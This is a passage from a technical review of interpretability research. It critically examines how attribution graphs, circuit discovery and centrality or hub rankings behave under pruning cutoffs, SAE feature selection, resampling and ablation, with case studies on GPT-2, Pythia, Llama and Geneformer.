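A strict cutoff can also remove nodes that matter mainly in combination. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair et al., 2025) studied how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" in sentences where John gives Mary an apple. Several attention heads, called S-inhibition heads, help stop the model from repeating "John". Each has a low attribution score, and attribution patching lost some of them when it removed 94% of the edges.

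Gu and colleagues kept these heads by using attribution patching only for a lenient first round of pruning, then applying a slower method that optimizes all remaining edges together. The combination took 26 minutes, compared with 49 minutes for the slower method alone and four seconds for attribution patching alone. Measured against a circuit researchers had worked out by hand, its accuracy was 0.759, compared with 0.772 for the slower method and 0.698 for attribution patching. This is one task on one small model, but it suggests that a low score for a single node is weak grounds for deleting it.

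### Features near the selection cutoff

An SAE applies its own cutoff before anyone prunes the graph. In a TopK SAE, a feature whose score falls just short of the $k$ largest never becomes a node. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines what happens when an intervention moves features across this cutoff. A feature's margin is how far its score must move for the feature to enter or leave the top $k$.

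Let $p_j$ be the score of feature $j$, and $\delta_j$ the change in that score that an attribution graph predicts for an intervention. The standard graph keeps the features that the SAE selected before the intervention. Li's "margin graph" selects again, keeping the $k$ features with the largest positive values of $p_j + \delta_j$. Both graphs predict an activation of $p_j + \delta_j$ for each feature they keep and zero for every other feature.

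Suppose an SAE keeps the two features with the highest scores, and the top three scores are 5, 3 and 2.95. If an intervention lowers the second feature's score from 3 to 2.9, that feature drops out. Its activation falls from 3 to 0, and the third feature's activation rises from 0 to 2.95. The standard graph predicts only that the second feature's activation falls by 0.1.

Li tested how often this happens in SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small language models. Each test paired SAEs at two consecutive layers. Five public pairs used the TopK rule, and one used the ReLU rule, which keeps every positive score. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li set each selected feature to zero in turn and compared the predicted change at the next layer with the true change. The error is the size of the difference between them divided by the size of the true change, so a prediction of no change has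 an error of 1.

| Effect of setting one feature to zero | Five TopK pairs | ReLU pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the next layer's selection changes | 74–89% | 69% |
| Share of the squared change due to features that enter or leave | 73–84% | 5% |
| Median error, standard graph | 0.739–0.803 | 0.075 |
| Median error, margin graph | 0.032–0.128 | 0.022 |

On the main pair, at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, selecting the features again reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. The standard graph did well on the ReLU pair because a ReLU feature's activation changes gradually as it crosses zero. Under the TopK rule, a feature's activation jumps between zero and a value near the cutoff. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero when its score is below that feature's own threshold. Features can jump under this rule too, but Li measured only TopK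 and ReLU.

Competition between features explains much of the improvement. In a control, Li predicted every feature's score but compared it with the old cutoff. Across all cases where Li removed a feature, halved it or reduced it by 10%, the median error on the main pair was 0.516 for the control and 0.033 for the margin graph.

The size of the intervention also matters. Reducing a feature by 10% changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases, and the standard graph's median error was at most 0.02. When Li removed all 16 selected features at a position on the main pair, the margin graph did slightly worse than the standard graph (0.670 against 0.631) because its linear prediction of the scores is less accurate for large changes.

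The margin graph predicted the features better than the standard graph did, but its predictions of the output were worse. Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237.

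This happened because the SAE exaggerates the change. On the TopK pairs, the features that entered or left represented a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the model's activations. The SAE's reconstruction error normally changes too and cancels the excess, but the test held it fixed. So a feature can appear or disappear as a node while the model's own activity changes much less. Its absence from a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the corresponding information.

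Predictions over two steps were worse still. When Li passed the predicted change through the SAE features of a middle layer, the error was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph, about as bad as predicting no change. A prediction that stayed in the residual stream had an error of 0.053. Influence scores also multiply effects along paths through features, so this result is a reason to test long paths separately, though transcoder graphs should be less affected because they have direct edges that skip layers.

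The selection cutoff also makes graphs from separately trained SAEs look more different than they are. Li trained pairs of SAEs from six random starting points and tried to reconstruct one pair's graph from another pair's graph. Only 20% of the feature directions matched a single direction in the other SAE, so Li expressed each direction as a combination of several.

For the features selected in the first graph, this recovered 0.85 of the squared norm (the sum of the squared edge weights) when the second graph included all its features, but only 0.47 when it included just its selected features. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of this drop, while adding back a random 10% reversed 11%. Much of the disagreement between two graphs of the same model can therefore come from features that narrowly missed selection.

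### New samples and new settings

Circuit graphs over attention heads and MLPs depend on the sentences used to find them, even though they don't depend on an SAE. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as an estimate from a sample. They studied GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and continuing a span of years with a later year. For each task, they drew 100 data sets from the original by sampling with replacement (bootstrapping) and found a circuit for each data set. They also tried newly generated data and paraphrased prompts.

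| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard similarity of the circuits' edges | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New data of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task, so the averages for paraphrasing and resampling cover different tasks and can't show that paraphrasing is safer. A bootstrap sample also repeats some examples and typically contains only about 63% of the original ones.

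The circuits vary because the edge scores vary. Even with exact patching, which Méloux and colleagues had enough compute to run only on GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was often about half its mean. With the faster gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When the two are equal, an average over 100 examples has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Two edges whose true scores differ by 5% would then be ranked in the wrong order about 36% of the time, assuming independent errors. Near the cutoff, this can put the wrong edge in the circuit.

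Changing the method's settings had even larger effects. On the task with years, two settings for the instruction-tuned Llama model produced circuits with a Jaccard similarity of 0.086. The reported sizes imply that one circuit had 28 edges, the other had 10, and they shared 3. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so this check did not show which was better.

On the name task, the lowest similarity was 0.071, meaning that circuits of six and nine edges shared only one edge. Jaccard similarity changes in large steps for circuits this small. Replacing two of seven edges lowers it from 1 to 0.56. Many of these circuits also explained the model poorly, with those for the name task disagreeing with it on at least 69% of inputs. Their instability may not carry over to circuits that reproduce the model well.

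A better estimate can reduce the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, change how the score combines gradients on the way from the altered sentence to the original. If $a^k$ is the activation on an edge after $k$ of $K$ steps and $g^k$ is the gradient there, the usual score with integrated gradients and the new one are

$$I_{\text{usual}} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad I_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

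Suppose the activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 10 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 0. The usual score is the total change times the average gradient, 10 × 0.5 = 5, although the output did not respond while the edge was changing. The new score is 0. For each of three tasks and four models, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 sentences from about 10,000. Over a range of circuit sizes, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with the new score as with the usual one, and often more.

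Two circuits can have low overlap for several reasons, which Jaccard similarity alone doesn't distinguish. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that fewer edges carry a behaviour, then compares the circuits from three random seeds. On the task with names, the median Jaccard similarity was 0.53, but 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. These figures fit a pair in which one circuit is about 1.7 times the size of the other and nearly contains it. The similarity was 205 times what random edge sets of the same sizes would give.

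Circuits with different edges can also serve the same purpose. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits of SAE features to compute steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits built from two samples of sycophancy examples had an edge Jaccard similarity of 0.579, but their steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.969. Each vector averages over many features, so replacing some features changes it little. Rankings of individual features don't benefit from this averaging.

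Some procedures are much more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) ran its method 40 times on each of 100 image classes and found a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.973. But the runs differed only in which 1,000 random deletions they combined, which is an easier test than collecting new images or changing the scoring method.

### Different prompts and different tasks

Averaging over many prompts can also hide differences in how a model handles them. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in the verb task. In GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An average over both groups would describe neither well, and its top edges would depend on how many sentences the researcher included from each group. This need not contradict the high similarity that Méloux and colleagues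 found for paraphrased prompts, because they compared circuits averaged over whole data sets.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides evidence that some of these differences are superficial. It compared circuits for different groups of inputs in five Pythia models. Circuits from the same group overlapped slightly more than circuits from different groups. But for edges that two circuits shared, attribution was spread over the token positions in almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.978 even between groups. The shared edges therefore seemed to have the same function in both circuits, though this comparison can't show what the unshared edges do.

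Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a circuit works on other prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the top 5% of edges for variants of the same task had an average Jaccard similarity between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task and model. Two variants of an entity-tracking task had a similarity of 0.46. Using the first variant's circuit on the second lowered faithfulness from 93% to 39%, while the reverse lowered it only from 108% to 96%. Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference.

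The choice of nodes affects stability too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) with circuits made of single MLP neurons. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, with 1,000 examples per task. They kept the top 10% of nodes for each example, then defined the task's circuit as the nodes kept for at least half of the examples.

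They then measured consistency, which is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they switched off a task's own circuit, recorded the loss of accuracy, and subtracted the average loss from switching off the other tasks' circuits. They scored nodes with integrated gradients and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves attribution from layer to layer.

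| Measure | Scoring method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median) | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity (percentage points) | Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity (percentage points) | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 26.8 |

The same components recurred often, but with integrated gradients, switching off another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as switching off its own. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. A component may therefore rank consistently high only because almost every task depends on it. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. On Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE features behaved like neuron circuits and were only slightly more consistent,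 so features that rank high on one prompt may not rank high on the next.

These figures depend on the cutoffs. With integrated gradients, the median consistency of component circuits rose to 98.0% when Li and Subramani kept 30% of the nodes for each example. With the original 10%, the mean fell to 38.5% when a node had to appear for every example. The scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. Component circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23 between the two methods, while circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56 when both came from integrated gradients.

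### A stability test for centrality rankings

Most of these studies compare which edges or nodes survive. A researcher who wants to publish a list of central features can run a similar test on the ranking itself:

1. Choose the centrality score, the length of the list and the cutoffs in advance. One option is a list of 20 features and cutoffs at 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of node influence, along with the unpruned graph.
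2. Recompute the score at every cutoff and compare each ranking with the one from the unpruned graph. Report Kendall's tau for the nodes that remain and the overlap of the top 20, counting removed nodes as missing.
3. Build graphs for about 100 prompts that use several templates. Average each feature's score over the prompts, with a score of zero wherever it is inactive. Then draw 100 or more bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeat the ranking for each.
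4. Report the average overlap between the top-20 lists and the range of ranks that each feature takes. Repeat the comparison between templates, since a mixed sample can hide differences between them.

Building the graphs takes most of the time. *DifFRACT* reports 40 minutes per graph, so 100 prompts would take about 67 hours on one graphics processor. The bootstrap adds little time because it reuses the scores already computed for each prompt.

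The overlap needs to be compared with chance. Two random lists of $k$ nodes from a graph of $N$ share $k^2/N$ nodes on average. For 20 nodes out of 400, that is one node and a Jaccard similarity of about 0.03. For 200 out of 400, it is 100 nodes and a similarity of 0.33, so a similarity of 0.33 is well above chance for the short lists but no better than chance for the long ones. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean similarity above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. For lists of 20, this would require about 18 shared nodes.

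The test also needs a simple baseline, such as ranking features by layer or by how often they are active. A score that always ranked early or frequently active features first would be very stable, even if those features had little to do with the behaviour. If the baseline ranking is nearly the same as the centrality ranking, the stability of the centrality score is no evidence that it measures anything more than the baseline does.

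## Studies that read hubs and errors from graph structure

A centrality ranking that stays stable across prompts and cutoffs may still have little to do with the model's behaviour. Several studies look for a connection by computing statistics on many graphs and comparing them with an outcome, such as whether the model's answer was right. A sound comparison shows that the statistic predicts the outcome. Some of the studies also treat the central nodes as part of the mechanism that produces the outcome, a claim that needs separate evidence.

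Suppose a model gives 500 short answers, of which 70% are wrong, and 500 long answers, of which 30% are wrong. Each short answer's graph has 200 nodes, and each long answer's graph has 400. In every graph, the top node has ten times the average PageRank, so the maximum is 0.05 for short answers and 0.025 for long ones. A rule that predicts an error whenever the maximum exceeds 0.04 is right 70% of the time. But the maximum differs only because of graph size, since the hub is equally dominant in every graph, and it doesn't help predict errors among answers of the same length.

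A node can also be part of the mechanism without predicting errors. For example, if every answer depends on a feature that represents the question's subject, removing that feature would change most outputs, but its centrality might be the same in right and wrong answers.

### Errors in step-by-step reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to detect wrong reasoning steps from attribution graphs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote out solutions to Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each step, they built a graph at the step's last token, with a TopK transcoder in place of every MLP, and pruned it to 80% of the influence. The classifier received three groups of statistics:

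- Global statistics: the number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, and the model's confidence in the next token.
- Node statistics: influence scores, activations and the number of features in each layer.
- Topological statistics: the mean and maximum of degree and betweenness, along with density, edge weights, path lengths and the number of disconnected parts.

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a random wrong step gets a higher error score than a random correct one, expressed as a percentage. Guessing gives 50. The classifier reached 92.47 on arithmetic, 75.87 on Boolean expressions and 70.17 on GSM8K, compared with 76.45, 58.81 and 62.55 for the best of ten other methods, which used the model's confidence or its activations. To see which statistics mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed one group of statistics at a time on the arithmetic task.

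| Statistics used | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when the classifier catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 92.47 | 37.1% |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 | 39.2% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 44.5% |
| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 49.1% |

Removing the topological group lowered AUROC the least, by 1.6 points, and centrality scores are only part of that group. The test set contained about 370 wrong arithmetic steps, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly one point. Comparing two classifiers on the same steps is more precise, but a 1.6-point drop is still weak evidence that hubs help to predict errors. The drop may also understate the group's value because the feature groups overlap. Density depends on the number of nodes, for example, so the classifier can partly reconstruct the removed features from the remaining ones. Training the classifier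 on centrality scores alone would show how much information they contain.

The classifier is also far from a practical error detector, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. Out of 10,000 steps, it would have to flag about 3,660 correct ones to catch 114 of the 120 errors.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that failed computations produce graphs with a distinctive structure. The classifier may instead recognize the kind of step on which the model tends to fail. One of the statistics that separated right from wrong steps on GSM8K was the total number of active features. Each transcoder keeps 128 features per token, and the model has 32 layers, so each token has 4,096 active features. If the total covers the whole prompt, it is almost exactly proportional to the prompt's length. Prompt length could differ between right and wrong steps because long problems are harder, or because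 the model tends to fail at a particular stage of the solution.

How the data set handles errors may add to this. Steps after an error are hard to label, so Zhao and colleagues discarded them. A wrong step is therefore always the last one kept from its solution, while correct steps come from every position. They checked one aspect of difficulty, the number of operators in an expression, and the classifier outperformed the other methods at each level they tested. But they report no control for the step's position, the length of the prompt or the operation involved.

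A comparison in the paper's appendix suggests that step difficulty explains part of the result. When the graph came from the last token before the step instead of the step's own last token, AUROC was still 85.95 on arithmetic and 68.66 on Boolean expressions. On GSM8K it was 70.32, about the same as after the step. A graph made before the model writes a step can't show how the model carried out that step. It could reflect a plan that is already wrong, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, or just a step the model is likely to get wrong.

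The classifiers also transferred poorly between tasks.

| Trained on | AUROC on Boolean | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

Two of the results are below 50, so the statistics that indicated an error on one task tended to indicate a correct step on the other. Zhao and colleagues infer that different tasks fail in different ways. The results would look the same if each classifier had learned which steps are difficult in its own data set. Either way, no graph statistic in the study works as a general sign of faulty reasoning.

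The paper offers two interventions as evidence that the fingerprints are causal. In the first, the model multiplied too early while evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The classifier flagged the step, and its most important statistics pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer. Zhao and colleagues traced this activation to a feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added first and reached the right answer. In the second, they corrected an error by amplifying a multiplication feature. These cases show that the two features could affect the answer, but Zhao and colleagues chose them for their activation and meaning, not because they were hubs.

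Degree and betweenness would be hard to interpret on these graphs even if they had improved the predictions a lot. The software setting allows at most 4,096 feature nodes, so a graph for a 200-token prompt starts with about 0.5% of the active features. Pruning then removes more, and the rule for removing edges favours influential nodes. The paper also doesn't specify how it converted edge weights into lengths for betweenness. A researcher who wants to identify hubs needs to know what these statistics measure, which isn't necessary for using them in a classifier.

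### Wrong answers from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines why models still give wrong answers. The researchers used Llama 3 8B Instruct on three question sets that require combining facts from several passages. For each set, they built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, as judged by another language model. They merged all features at each token position, so the nodes are tokens.

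Guo and colleagues compared six statistics. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and higher average degree and density than those of wrong answers. They also had fewer disconnected triads (groups of three nodes with no edges), more triads in which two nodes point to the third, and a lower maximum PageRank. Results for a second model, Qwen3 8B, were similar. The researchers conclude that correct answers come from deep reasoning that spreads over much of the evidence, while in wrong answers a few dominant nodes carry too much of the information.

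Balancing the samples keeps unequal numbers of right and wrong answers from affecting the comparison, and each question came with a fixed amount of retrieved text. However, the model wrote out its reasoning, so answer length could vary, and Guo and colleagues report no control for it or for graph size. Maximum PageRank tends to fall as a graph grows, and the longest path can grow with the number of tokens. In one of their examples, the wrong answer names an actor and stops, while the correct one goes on to name the character the actor played. An answer that stops early will tend to have a smaller graph and shorter paths, regardless of why it stopped.

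Graph size can't easily explain every difference. If larger graphs had the same average degree as smaller ones, they would be less dense, but the correct answers had denser graphs. The study's own statistics would allow a direct check, because average degree and density are

$$\text{AvgDeg} = \frac{2m}{n}, \qquad \text{Dens} = \frac{m}{n(n-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of edges and $n$ the number of nodes. Dividing the first by the second gives $2(n-1)$. Anyone with both values for each graph can therefore recover its size and compare answers whose graphs are equally large.

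The six statistics also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, a difference in density alone can change the share of disconnected triads. If edges joined 10% of node pairs at random, 73% of triads would be disconnected, compared with 51% if edges joined 20% of pairs. The paper is also inconsistent about triads in which two nodes point to a third. It first describes them as places where information merges, but later interprets their frequency in correct answers as information spreading to several destinations.

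It is unclear what kind of node has the highest PageRank. If the edges run from sources to targets, PageRank tends to rise towards the end of the graph, so the top node could be the token the model is about to predict. A high maximum would then reflect how the graph ends, and would not mean that the model relied too heavily on one piece of evidence. Reporting which node ranked highest in each graph would settle this.

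Guo and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect wrong answers from the graphs. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. But only the detector learned from labelled examples. One of its inputs is a sum over all nodes, which can reveal the size of the graph. A better baseline would be a classifier trained only on the lengths of the prompt and answer.

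Their intervention strengthened attention among the question's tokens in early layers, weakened early attention to the retrieved text, and strengthened attention between the question and the answer in later layers. On 667 questions with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 questions. The result supports the view that the balance of attention between question and documents affects accuracy, although the team seems to have used the same 667 questions to find the problem and to test the remedy. The experiment does not test the claim about hubs, because the intervention acts on whole groups of tokens regardless of their PageRank.

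The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't show why the model attended to a misleading passage. Newer tools may help. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announce in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can generate graphs for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that include attention features and the features that made each of them attend where it did.

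### Hub features in a model of cells

Geneformer is a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. Each token is a gene, and the genes appear in order of activity. Two studies by the same author draw graphs of its SAE features, using ablation to find the edges. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced 120 features, 30 in each of four layers. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active on at least 0.1% of tokens.

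Both studies set a source feature to zero and measure how much each feature in later layers changes. They keep an edge if

$$|d| = \frac{|\text{mean change across cells}|}{\text{standard deviation}} > 0.5$$

and the change has the same sign in more than 70% of cells. The edges therefore come from interventions, which is stronger evidence than co-occurrence. But a feature's degree is only a count of the later features it affects, and neither study tests whether the features with the highest degree matter more to Geneformer's output than others do.

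The exhaustive study found 1,393,850 edges. The average feature had 343 and the median feature 284, while 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000. Kendiukhov compares this distribution to those of scale-free networks and suggests that the hubs may be bottlenecks. However, the concentration is modest. The 72 hubs have between 6% and 7% of all edges, based on the counts above and the published list of the top 20 hubs, and the top feature has 2,138, about six times the average. A cutoff on effect size can also exaggerate differences between features, as it does in thresholded correlation graphs.

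Frequency is another possible explanation. Beyond the 0.1% minimum, the study doesn't control for how often a feature is active. According to *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), the cells had 2,028 tokens on average, so ablating the rarest features changes about two tokens per cell, while ablating a feature active on 5% of tokens changes about 100. The more frequent feature could affect more later features simply because ablating it alters more of the input to later layers. Comparing hubs with equally frequent features, or removing a random direction of the same size at the same tokens, would help separate these explanations.

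The exhaustive study gives the selective approach an average degree of 1,737 edges per feature, five times its own average of 343, but this figure divides 52,116 edges by 30 features when the edges came from all 120 features in four layers. The edge count also seems to leave many out, since the selective study's totals for those layers add up to 164,872. The selective study itself reports an average of 1,389 for layer 5. The remaining difference between the two studies' averages comes mostly from the number of later layers measured.

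| Layer 5 | Selective | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Mean edges, all measured layers | 1,389 | 343 |
| Mean edges to layer 6 | 191 | 171 |
| Mean edges to layer 17 | 62 | 63 |

In the two layers where both studies give figures, the averages are close, but even this comparison is uncertain because the studies used different numbers of cells. Kendiukhov suggests that using 20 cells made small effects harder to detect, but edges are kept when their effect size passes a fixed cutoff, and measuring an effect on fewer cells can push it above the cutoff as well as below. If changes varied normally around zero, about 4% of pairs would exceed the 0.5 cutoff by chance with 20 cells, and practically none with 200. Requiring a consistent sign would remove some of these. The exhaustive study kept 2.5%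 of about 56 million possible edges, so chance may account for a noticeable part of the edges it kept. Repeating the analysis for the 72 hubs with 200 new cells would show how many keep their rank.

The exhaustive study also warns about annotation bias. The selective study traced only features with many known biological associations, and 8 of the top 20 hubs in the exhaustive graph have none, so tracing only annotated features would miss them. However, 46% of all 4,065 features lack annotations, so about nine of 20 randomly chosen features would have none. Hubs are no more likely to lack annotations than other features, and these numbers don't fit the statement in the paper's conclusion that unannotated hubs dominate the graph. Sample size matters more, because a random sample of 30 features would include on average only 0.15 of the top 20 hubs.

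### Depth and overlap in the Geneformer graphs

In the selective study, the five features with the most outgoing edges are all in layer 0, and Kendiukhov describes them as broadcasting information to the whole network. But depth affects the number of outgoing edges, because a feature in layer 0 can affect 17 later layers, while one in layer 15 can affect only two.

| Source layer | Later layers | Mean edges per feature | Mean edges per later layer |
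|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2,459 | 145 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,389 | 116 |
| 11 | 6 | 1,033 | 172 |
| 15 | 2 | 615 | 307 |

Features in layer 15 have the most edges per available layer, and those in layer 0 rank third. The ranking therefore depends on how the researcher counts edges. Counting per available layer is an imperfect correction, because effects can fade with distance and layer 15 has only nearby targets.

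The features with the most incoming edges are all in layer 16, which Kendiukhov interprets as integrating information. They receive edges from 88 to 93 of the 120 traced features. Only layers 16 and 17 come after all four source layers, so only their features could receive edges from all 120. A feature in layers 12 to 15 could have at most 90 incoming edges, so it would need an edge from nearly every traced feature in earlier layers to match most of these hubs. A feature in layer 3 could have at most 30.

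The hubs also changed with the SAE. When Kendiukhov kept the model and cells the same but used SAEs trained on more types of tissue, the top hubs were features for histone modification and RNA processing instead of Golgi organization and RNA methylation. The new runs traced a different selection of features, which may account for part of the change. Still, the hubs found with one SAE can't be assumed to be the model's own central concepts.

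Kendiukhov found that 91% to 95% of the features affected by ablation also appeared in a co-occurrence graph based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), and concluded that each method validates the other. The overlap is weak evidence for this because the PMI graph included nearly every feature, so a random set of features would have overlapped with it almost as much.

| Source and target layers | Affected features that are also in the PMI graph | Share of all 4,608 features in the PMI graph |
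|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 and 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 and 17 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

The selective study also links centrality to disease, reporting a median of 14 edges for disease-related biological processes and 3 for other processes. However, the disease keywords were so broad that they matched 1,073 of 1,126 processes, leaving 53 for comparison. A process that labels many features will also have more edges than one that labels a single feature. Comparing processes that label equal numbers of features would remove this advantage.

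Kendiukhov also tested the graph's predictions against experiments that reduced the activity of individual genes in real cells. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the predicted and measured sizes of the changes had a correlation of 0.038. Geneformer may still use these features internally, since the experiments test how accurately the model represents cells, not how it computes its outputs. But the result is a reason not to treat a hub feature's biological label as evidence that the labelled process is central in the cell.

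### Small patterns in attribution graphs

Motif analysis looks at small patterns of edges instead of individual nodes. Lin and colleagues describe circuit-motifs, a tool by Michael J. Kenney that applies it to attribution graphs. The tool counts all 16 possible patterns of directed edges among three nodes and compares the counts with those in randomized graphs. In an analysis of 99 graphs, the null model used 1,000 randomized versions of each graph that preserved every node's in-degree and out-degree. Its stated rule was that edges run only from earlier to later layers.

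Two patterns were more common than in the randomized graphs. One was the feedforward loop, an acyclic pattern in which A affects C both directly and through B. It was overrepresented in all 99 graphs, by an average of 25.7 standard deviations. The other, a chain of three nodes, was overrepresented in 97% of the graphs, by an average of 19.8 standard deviations. If the null model worked as intended, node degrees alone can't explain these results.

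Some edges in the randomized graphs probably didn't run to later layers, as edges in attribution graphs must. Patterns in which two nodes point to each other were 15 to 17 standard deviations less common in the attribution graphs than in the randomized ones. Neither kind of graph can contain such patterns if all its edges run to later layers, so both counts should have been zero. This would also affect the main result, because a null model that allows cycles would make feedforward loops in the real graphs look more unusual than they are. Every triangle in a graph with strictly ordered layers is a feedforward loop, but a triangle whose edges have random directions is a cycle a quarter of the time.

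Chen, Matejek and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks*, warn that comparing a motif's count with its expected count under a null model can be misleading. The counts of the 16 three-node patterns always add up to the number of possible triples, so if one pattern is more common than expected, others must be less common. The size of the deviations also depended strongly on the size of the graph. The rank correlation between the feedforward-loop deviation and the number of edges was 0.86. Rescaling each graph's 16 deviations to a common total size reduced this correlation to −0.02.

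The rescaled profiles were very similar across all types of task, from arithmetic to creative writing. No two types were more alike than chance would predict, and random groups of graphs resembled each other even more closely than the task groups. The shared pattern may therefore reflect the graphs' layered structure more than anything specific to a task.

The null model preserves degrees, so it can't be used to test whether hubs matter. In a graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the analysis still identifies one hub, a feature that promotes the names of capitals and is the endpoint of five feedforward loops. The analysis interprets this feature as a point where the model selects between a general answer and "Austin". This interpretation fits the feature labels and edge signs, but it is a hypothesis about one prompt. The feature could also have many incoming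 edges because it is in a late layer, and the analysis did not include a test of whether switching it off changes the answer.

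## Whether central nodes matter when they are removed

Researchers can test a centrality ranking by switching off the top nodes and measuring how much the output changes. They have done this for the influence score, for hubs in a correlation graph of neurons, and for a PageRank score on input tokens. The central nodes usually had larger effects than the alternatives, but most of these experiments don't separate centrality from simpler properties such as activation size.

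### Ablation checks of the influence score

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts. They measured each effect as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the ablation, which is zero if the probabilities don't change. On log scales, the effect correlated most strongly with the feature's influence score, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the output, and then by its activation.

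Ameisen and colleagues also tested how features influence each other. They ablated a feature and measured how much each downstream feature's activation changed, relative to its original value. The Spearman (rank) correlation between these changes and the predicted influence was 0.72. If the data were normally distributed, the score would put about 76% of comparisons in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They don't compare this correlation with a simpler baseline. The number of layers between two features could account for part of it, because features in neighbouring layers may have both higher predicted influence and larger real effects.

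Ameisen and colleagues' method of intervention also makes part of the test easy to pass. A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, so they change its contribution over a chosen range of layers. They hold the MLP outputs within that range at values computed in advance, which prevents knock-on effects there, and they keep the attention patterns frozen. The change then reaches a later feature through the same linear route that was used to compute the edge in the graph. They therefore warn that experiments with frozen attention are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects, and are certain to do so if the range ends at the target's layer.

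Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of a word. Inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, so only the changes in C and the word's logit test the graph. The correlation of 0.72 combines direct and indirect effects. A separate correlation for targets that the inhibited feature reaches mainly through other features would be more informative.

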